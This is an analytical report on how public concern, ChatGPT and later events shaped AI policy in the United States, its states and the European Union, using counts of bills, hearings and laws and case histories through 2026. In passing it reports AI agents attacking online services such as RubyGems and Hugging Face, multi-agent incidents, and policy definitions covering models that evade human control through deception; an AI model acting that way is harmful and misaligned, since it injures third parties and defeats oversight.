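If public pressure drove AI policy, concern should have risen before governments acted. President Biden's executive order and Britain's summit at Bletchley Park did follow the jump in concern that Pew measured by early August 2023, but the European Commission's proposed AI law of 2021 and China's rules on generated media came before it. The order is unclear for the first half of 2023, including Britain's announcement of its summit in June, because Pew did not measure concern between mid-December and the end of July. AIMS results suggest that some of the rise had happened by May, but the public and politicians may have been reacting to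 the same news.

The level of public concern also cannot explain why US policy moved first one way and then the other, because it hardly changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Pew's figure was 51% in the survey before he did so and 50% in the one after. The figure had moved by no more than two points in three years when alarm about AI spread through Congress in September 2026.

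Public concern may still have made action easier, because a politician who proposed rules for AI after 2023 could expect most voters to approve, including many Republicans. But politicians had little reason to fear losing an election for ignoring the subject. In April 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff who answered Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

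Data centres are the clearest case of public pressure. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* shows that opposition to new ones nearby rose 12 points during 2026, to 61%, while Americans' broader views of AI remained stable. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres before the Center published this result, so the survey does not show whether opposition grew before or after the politicians acted. In November, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Mills reports little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

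Some of these voters were probably expressing wider unease about AI through the only decision they could make. Others objected to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and damage to the environment. AI does cause these problems, but they had been marginal in the early debates about both AI safety and Responsible AI. Few early AI guidelines mentioned sustainability.

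## What counts of bills, laws and hearings show

Legislators had little electoral reason to act on AI, but their records show that they gave it much more time after ChatGPT's release. Congressional hearings on AI multiplied immediately, and most of the growth in state AI laws came from 2024 onwards. Few of those laws concerned catastrophic risk. Most of the figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI).

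### Bills in Congress

Congress had taken up AI well before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the 116th Congress, which sat from January 2019 to January 2021, as the most AI-focused in history. Bloomberg Government searched all legislation, whether passed or only introduced, for AI keywords and found 173 pieces that focused on AI or contained language about it. Mentions of AI across legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service briefings had more than tripled since the previous Congress.

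Later editions count bills by calendar year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 88 AI-related bills introduced by members of Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The 2022 figure is a low base, since Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts 134 in 2021. Members tend to introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress, because a bill stays alive until the Congress ends. The number of bills rose 35% from 2021 to 2023, both first years, and about 150% from 2022 to 2024, both second years.

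Adding up each Congress's two years gives a fairer comparison.

| Congress | AI-related bills introduced | AI-related bills passed | Mentions of AI in committee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–20) | 173 | 6 | 70 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 222 | 12 | 73 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 392 | 5 | 136 |

The 173 bills and 70 reports come from Bloomberg Government's broader keyword search, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. The total for the 118th Congress uses 171 bills for 2023, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) revised the earlier figure of 181.

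The number of AI-related bills rose by 28% between the first two Congresses counted and by 77% between the last two, so interest was growing before ChatGPT and grew faster afterwards. But Congress passed fewer AI-related laws after the release. It passed nine in 2022, few of which ChatGPT could have influenced, and one in 2023.

### Who testified

The number of witnesses at hearings is a better sign of what Congress took seriously than the number of bills, because a hearing uses up a committee's time, while a member can introduce a bill with little effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2022 and 131 in 2023, a sevenfold rise. The annual number had been low and stable from 2020 to 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), so the rise did not continue an earlier trend. The number fell in 2024 and recovered to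 102 in 2025.

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and appointed new committee chairs, which may have affected the choice of hearings. The new chairs are unlikely to account for a sevenfold rise in hearings on one subject, but annual totals cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of later events in 2023.

| Witnesses' sector | 115th (2017–18) | 116th (2019–20) | 117th (2021–22) | 118th (2023–24) | 119th (2025 only) |
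|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Other, including non-profits | 26% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 38% |

Industry's share nearly tripled over the whole period. It doubled before the first Congress after ChatGPT's release, did not rise during that Congress, and rose by ten percentage points afterwards. Academics' share rose in 2023 and 2024, then fell to its lowest level.

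The early percentages are based on very few witnesses. Those for the 115th Congress are consistent with a total of 23, three from industry and eight from government. The 2025 percentages correspond to about 38 witnesses from industry and 10 from government. Congress thus heard from about as many government witnesses as before, but many more from industry.

Stanford HAI describes industry as the largest group of witnesses in 2025, but the "other" category was slightly larger. That category is too broad to show which concerns were represented, since it could include a civil rights organisation, a group worried about human extinction and a free-market think tank.

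Industry supplied just over a quarter of witnesses across all AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, but some hearings had a very different mix. Leach (2026) found that participants in the "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in those years, "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

### Laws in the states

State legislatures passed far more AI laws than Congress did. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 10 state AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. In successive editions of its report, the totals were 21 for 2022, 49 for 2023 and 131 for 2024. The steepest rise, in 2024, came more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Most states finish their legislative sessions by July, so legislators who first tried the chatbot in December 2022 had only a few months to draft and pass anything in 2023.

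The number of bills introduced grew even faster. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Fewer than one in eight of the 2025 bills became law that year.

Growth in the number of new state AI laws may have stopped in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Only 29 states had passed one, down from 39, although legislatures in ten of the other states were still in session. President Trump had tried to discourage such laws by threatening lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Brennen thinks these threats may have reduced the number of states acting more than the number of laws.

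The trackers' counts of laws are close for 2025, with 144 or 145 from MultiState, 150 from Stanford HAI and 159 from Brennen's centre at New York University. They differ more for 2024, with 99 from MultiState and 131 from Stanford HAI. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars and face recognition, while Stanford HAI searches mainly for the phrase "artificial intelligence".

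### Parliaments around the world

Mentions of AI in the world's parliaments also rose, but Stanford HAI has changed both the countries it covers and its way of counting.

| Edition of the AI Index | Countries and territories | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 81 | 1,547 | 1,340 | | |
| 2024 | 80 | | 1,247 | 2,175 | |
| 2025 | 75 | | | 1,557 | 1,889 |

Only figures in the same row can be compared. The 2024 edition, which used one method for both years, shows a 74% rise in mentions from 2022 to 2023. Mentions rose by another 21% in 2024. Comparing 1,247 mentions in 2022 with 1,557 in 2023 would give a rise of only 25%, but those figures come from different rows.

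The 2025 edition counts a legislative session only once, however often its members mention AI. This greatly reduced the figures for some countries. Britain's total was 1,490 mentions for 2016 to 2023 in the 2024 edition, but only 710 for 2016 to 2024 in the 2025 edition.

Legislators were already discussing AI more often before the large jump in mentions in 2023. Mentions had grown about six and a half times between 2016 and 2022, despite a dip in 2022.

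The number of AI-related laws passed worldwide fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. It recovered to 40 in 2024, but after later revisions to the figures, 2022 remained the record year. Laws take time to pass, so a delay after ChatGPT's release is unsurprising. But many of the laws passed in 2022 must have been in preparation before ChatGPT existed.

### What a count includes

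A law can enter these totals because of a single phrase. One "AI-related" law from 2022 was California's state budget, which included $1.3 million to improve a university childcare centre and give it a classroom that used AI. Another was a Maryland conservation law that called for officials to consider whether AI could help restore Chesapeake Bay. The counts of parliamentary mentions have the same weakness because they include both a Zambian minister describing a weather forecasting project and a British MP asking whether automated financial services would discriminate.

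Of the 28 AI-related laws that countries passed in 2023, Stanford HAI classed only two as mainly about AI, 18 as having significant provisions on it and eight as mentioning it in passing. Among those with at least significant provisions, laws that promoted AI outnumbered laws that restricted it by 13 to 8. The number of restrictive laws had risen by one each year since 2020, from five to eight, so it grew no faster in ChatGPT's first year than before.

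Counts can also understate legislation, because an omnibus law, which combines many measures in one text, counts once even if it contains a dozen separate provisions on AI. The American defence budget law is a regular example. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI also switched to another database and limited its international count to the G20. The American total for 2016 to 2025 was 25 laws, two fewer than the previous edition had reported for a period one year shorter.

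Counts can also stay level while policy reverses, because an order that loosens rules is counted the same way as one that tightens them. Federal bodies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. These totals include presidential orders, and the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 2025 regulations. One of them was President Trump's January order, which replaced President Biden's policy on AI with one that aimed to remove restrictions.

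### How much of the increase concerned AI safety

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* provides the best evidence on what American AI laws cover. It sorts the 144 state laws of 2025 by what they require. The last column below is a rough judgement of which field each group is closest to.

| What the law does | Laws | Share | Closest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 46% | Shared (misuse) |
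| Sets other requirements for private developers or users of AI | 26 | 18% | Mostly Responsible AI |
| Sets requirements only for public bodies | 22 | 15% | Responsible AI |
| Sets no requirements, for example by creating a study group | 27 | 19% | Neither |
| Requires safety reports from developers of frontier AI | 2 | 1% | AI safety |

The states passed only 21 AI laws in 2022, so this breakdown also roughly describes the increase since then. About a third of the added laws belonged to Responsible AI and nearly a fifth to neither field. Almost half dealt with deepfakes, which can be counted under both fields, though fake pornography and election videos are far from the dangers named in the Statement on AI Risk. About one in seventy was aimed at catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

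Most of the 2023 laws listed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* were also about Responsible AI. Six states limited the use of AI to profile people, three passed laws on AI in policing, and three acted against deepfakes in political advertising. In the first half of 2026, the leading subject was companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Brennen counts 14 new laws on them, most of which require warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm. The states also passed 28 laws on data centres, many about electricity prices, water and planning. Meanwhile, broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, a central aim of Responsible AI, weakened.

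The subjects of congressional hearings are harder to classify. Stanford HAI's figures by subject combine the years 2017 to 2025, although more than half of the witnesses appeared in 2023 and 2025. In the House, 38 of 283 witnesses (13%) appeared at hearings on privacy, legal questions or the rights and protection of users, which are familiar concerns of Responsible AI. Another 136 (48%) appeared at hearings about particular sectors or about promoting and using AI, on subjects such as finance, research, education and the modernisation of government. Some of these witnesses probably discussed fairness, for example in lending, so 13% is a minimum for Responsible AI's share.

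The remaining 109 House witnesses (39%) spoke at hearings on general AI governance or on national security and defence. There is no separate category for catastrophic risk, so most testimony about it must be in this group, though much of the group's testimony was probably about other matters. A witness for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described testifying at three House hearings within three months in 2025, on competition with China, whether federal or state governments should regulate AI, and the government's own use of AI. The Senate gave more attention to general questions, and 53 of its 139 witnesses spoke at hearings on AI governance.

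The focus also shifted within hearings on governance during the first year. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports an analysis of 28 hearings, which found that members began 2023 by playing deepfake audio and discussing a new federal agency for AI, and ended it by favouring separate, risk-based rules for each sector. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, which had an interest in the outcome.

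The number of AI safety laws understates their importance, because a few of them can cover most of the leading American developers. A deepfake law, by comparison, usually applies in one state to people who make or share certain images. The two state laws of 2025 that required safety reports came from New York and California, where many of the companies that build frontier AI are based. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that added yearly outside audits.

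## Case history of the United States

Congress spent much more time on AI after ChatGPT's release, but presidents and state governments made most of the decisions that imposed duties. Some of those decisions were already in progress in November 2022, and officials have explained what prompted others.

### Frameworks already under way

In January 2021 Congress ordered NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST circulated drafts in March and August 2022 and published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The framework has four functions, which are to govern, map, measure and manage risk. For example, a hospital following it when buying diagnostic software would make someone responsible for the software, identify which patients its mistakes could hurt, test how often it makes them, and then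 decide whether to fix it, restrict it or drop it.

ChatGPT did not prompt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, though a count of policies issued in early 2023 would include it. ChatGPT probably did bring the framework more readers, and in July 2024 NIST added a companion volume on generative AI.

The White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice that a system is in use, and a human alternative. The Blueprint had no legal force, and its examples concerned people such as tenants, patients and job applicants. In an order on racial equity in February 2023, President Biden told federal agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Federal policy was moving slowly towards Responsible AI and would probably have continued to do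 so without ChatGPT. The federal government was not preparing a comparable text on loss of control over AI.

### From the White House meeting to the executive order

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. President Biden joined them briefly and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Meta was not invited, although it was far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic. The guest list shows ChatGPT's influence, since it would have been unlikely a year earlier.

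On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken by software that had cloned his voice. Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. The release of ChatGPT had led to Altman's testimony, but senators still did not discuss extinction readily.

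In July seven companies, including the four from the May meeting, made voluntary commitments to the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and study bias and threats to privacy. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market.

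Biden then signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". According to Reed, the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI system escapes control. Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, had also shown him ChatGPT in the Oval Office. Reed was promoting the order when he gave this account, so he had reason to choose vivid details. But ChatGPT could not have made most of what he listed, which supports the view that the focusing event was the spread of generative AI as a whole.

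### What each field contributed to the order

The order gave more than a hundred tasks to over fifty federal bodies. Its most demanding section drew on AI safety concerns. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government. The company also had to report how it protected the model from theft and what testers found when they tried to make it do dangerous things. No publicly known model had yet been trained with that much computation. The order's definition of a model that might pose serious risks included one that could evade human control through deception, so the fear of losing control of AI now helped to define a legal duty.

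More of the order dealt with the concerns of Responsible AI than with those of AI safety. It directed officials to prevent discrimination by software that screens tenants, decides who receives benefits or helps employers hire. It also directed the attorney general to report on AI in criminal justice and the Labor Department to write principles for protecting workers. Other passages, such as those on watermarks and on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, dealt with misuse, which concerns both fields.

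ChatGPT probably made more difference to the AI safety provisions than to the sections on discrimination, which extended the Blueprint and the February order. The reporting duty, by contrast, had no federal predecessor. However, GPT-4 or a later model might have alarmed officials before long even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

Administration officials did not accept that catastrophic risk should come first. In a speech in London two days after the signing, Harris asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an older person.

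### The reversal

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its 2024 platform, saying that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that called for AI systems free from "engineered social agendas".

The reversal went further against Responsible AI than against AI safety. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, but it also called for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of frontier models for national security risks. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards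 and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. AI safety did lose its one binding federal rule, the reporting duty.

Congress passed very little AI legislation in these years. The main exception was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and required websites to remove such images within 48 hours. That month the House passed a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after child safety groups and governors and state attorneys general from both parties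 objected to it.

Trump tried to achieve much of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The only state law the order named as an example of the problem was Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, which clearly falls under Responsible AI. The order also asked for proposals for a national law, which the White House released in March 2026. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" framework (quoted in EY, 2026).

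### California and New York

The dispute over state laws mattered to AI safety because states had begun to adopt rules that the federal government had dropped. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure taken from Biden's order. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

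Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because a small model used to run an electricity grid might be more dangerous than a large one that answers simple questions. Supporters replied that the largest models were the ones whose abilities nobody could predict. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown mechanism.

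New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, though the New York law gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

Using ChatGPT to write letters would have taught a voter little about the risks these laws address. ChatGPT influenced the laws mostly indirectly, through the federal order whose threshold they borrowed and through the commercial race that made frontier models a California industry worth regulating. The threshold remained in state law after Trump revoked the federal order.

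### A new model changes the White House's position

The administration began to change course before the alarm of September 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws in software. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired a draft order on AI safety, which Trump then backed away from. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical draft before abruptly postponing it in late May.

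Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs officials to devise a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

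PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this scheme closely with Biden's. Biden's order required companies to report on their models but not to hand them over. Trump's order has no requirements, but invites companies to hand over their models. It is also mainly about cyberattacks and has no provisions on discrimination. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) finds a closer precedent in the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023.

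### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his shares in the company to speak publicly, and that current employees supported him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

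Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build an off switch into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who had proposed licences for AI developers in September 2023, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

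No vote followed quickly. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring up only a narrow bill on data centres, and the House had four working days left before the election. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the main proposals to move. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, House committees had passed eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

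Several Republican senators thought the warnings were self-interested. Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, told Raw Story that giant companies appeared to want regulation that would protect them from new competitors (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Rick Scott said businesses had asked him for the same thing when he was governor of Florida. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell, and argued that the United States should not slow down, since China would not.

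Some critics on the left also suspected the companies' motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the mood "mass panic" and argued that existing laws could deal with the industry. They suggested that companies losing a lot of money might welcome a slowdown for financial reasons, and objected to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let the largest firms coordinate one.

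This suspicion is reasonable, since companies sometimes use regulation to keep rivals out. It fits the executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up a financial stake in his former employer. A warning that is useful to a company can also be correct. Some Democrats doubted the prediction itself. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility.

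The White House acted faster than Congress. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" to begin what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the era of super intelligence. By the next day he and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

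In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, it set deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that month, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These arrangements are based on agreement rather than statute, but companies may find it risky to refuse a task force whose members include the vice president and the head of the intelligence agencies.

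### AI in the midterm campaign

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, and some of them had campaigned against the technology industry. Just before the vote, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with paid advertising about holding technology companies to account. The group contrasts this with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The increase is real, but its size is hard to measure because the group campaigns against large technology companies and compares a count of races with a count of advertisements.

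Most of the advertising linked the AI industry to the cost of living or to corruption. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but others found it easier to attack data centres, tax breaks and donations to Trump. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races.

Industry-backed super PACs can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, but most of the Republicans they supported lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a group that favours regulation, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts. That is an overstatement, since many Republicans without such support also lost, and only about 1% of voters named AI as the main reason for their choice. Still, the result suggests that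 the industry's money was not enough to protect its allies in a bad year for their party.

### Three federal proposals

Proposals in Congress grew stricter over six months. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they backed the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that national standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

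By December Congress had three main proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
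| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding government standards and developer liability |

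The SAFE AI draft is the only one that addresses how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI limit the growth of a company's models' abilities, or the resources the company puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked governments for a moratorium, but no federal proposal of comparable standing took up the idea. The draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months.

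Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. This is some evidence against the theory that warnings from Anthropic's staff were part of a company plan to obtain strict regulation.

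The proposals face a president who has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of them, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House group on AI safety. It also quotes Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, who doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

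### The triggers of 2023 and 2026

Both waves of concern in Washington involved a product and warnings from insiders. The distinction between them is still useful, because a product started the first wave, while the second is usually attributed to insiders' warnings. Hinton and the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk were insiders, and they issued their warnings five months before Biden's order. In 2026, Mythos prompted a change in White House policy three months before Coxon wrote anything.

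AI systems had also done visible damage by then. Wimbish and Dayen describe reports that OpenAI's agents attacked two online services used by programmers, RubyGems and Hugging Face. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders in which a coalition cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" before it mentioned whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). Such incidents come closer to Thomas Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event than ChatGPT's release does, because they were sudden and harmed identifiable victims. Coxon's post may have persuaded politicians that the incidents were part of a larger danger.

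The two waves also put different subjects on the agenda. Anyone could try ChatGPT and imagine what it might do to schools, elections or jobs, and Biden's order covered a similarly wide range of problems. Coxon's warning was about extinction, and all three of the later proposals focus on the most capable models. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which usually work on everyday harms, signed the September letter even though it described AI as a catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risk.

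Legislators were better prepared in 2026 than in 2023. In May 2023 senators were still asking witnesses what an AI regulator might do. Three years later they had bills in committee, two state laws to copy, and a federal testing body, CAISI. All of these came after ChatGPT, which had helped to bring some of them about. ChatGPT therefore influenced the second wave partly through the institutions and proposals left from the first, but the alarm itself had newer causes.

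## Case histories of Britain, the European Union and the international summits

The European Union offers a clearer test of ChatGPT's influence than the United States, because its institutions wrote successive drafts of the AI Act before and after the chatbot's release. ChatGPT cannot have caused a rule that was already in a draft from mid-November 2022. Britain and the summits produced no such series of drafts, so the evidence there is mainly the order of events and what officials wrote at the time.

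### General-purpose AI in the early drafts

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each take a position and then negotiate a final text. In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. It wanted to ban a few uses, impose heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and impose none on most others.

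Two rules in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI resemble a response to ChatGPT, though they predate it. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) explains that developers would have to make sure people knew when they were dealing with an AI system, and that anyone who used AI to fabricate images, audio or video would have to disclose it. The disclosure rule did not cover text, which lawmakers added in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how well software could write.

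The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. A model that can translate, answer questions and write code has no single use, so it had no obvious place in a law about uses. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's work in late 2021, wanted to exclude such systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes a draft under which selling one would not by itself trigger any of the law's requirements.

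France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed this. Its May 2022 draft, quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), put duties on general-purpose systems that other companies might use for high-risk purposes. France did this to divide responsibility fairly. For example, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on a large model it has bought cannot check what the model learned in training, but the model's developer can.

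The Czech Republic chaired the last months of the Council's work. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that the member states' envoys unanimously agreed a text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, and sent it to ministers without changes. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release. Sorting AI policies by adoption date would therefore wrongly place this text among those written after ChatGPT's release.

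Under the Council's text, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose ones. The Commission would specify how in a later act, after consulting widely and assessing the likely effects. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly contradicted the law's risk-based approach, and feared that Europe would lose access to such systems in high-risk areas. The main arguments over these models had begun before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

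### What Parliament and the negotiators added

The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had published a draft in April 2022 and expected a committee vote in the first quarter of 2023. In February 2023 they suggested adding systems that write complex texts without human oversight to the high-risk list, which could have covered ChatGPT. They then chose a different approach, and the committees voted in May. The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

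The new approach would regulate "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose AI models, before anyone built them into a product. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* calls this perhaps the most significant departure from the earlier drafts. Developers would have to document their models and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. But Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes that no model would count as high-risk just for being a foundation model, so the strictest duties would not apply automatically.

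| Text | Date | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Slovenian draft | November 2021 | Outside the law unless combined with a high-risk use |
| French draft | May 2022 | Some duties if others might put it to high-risk uses |
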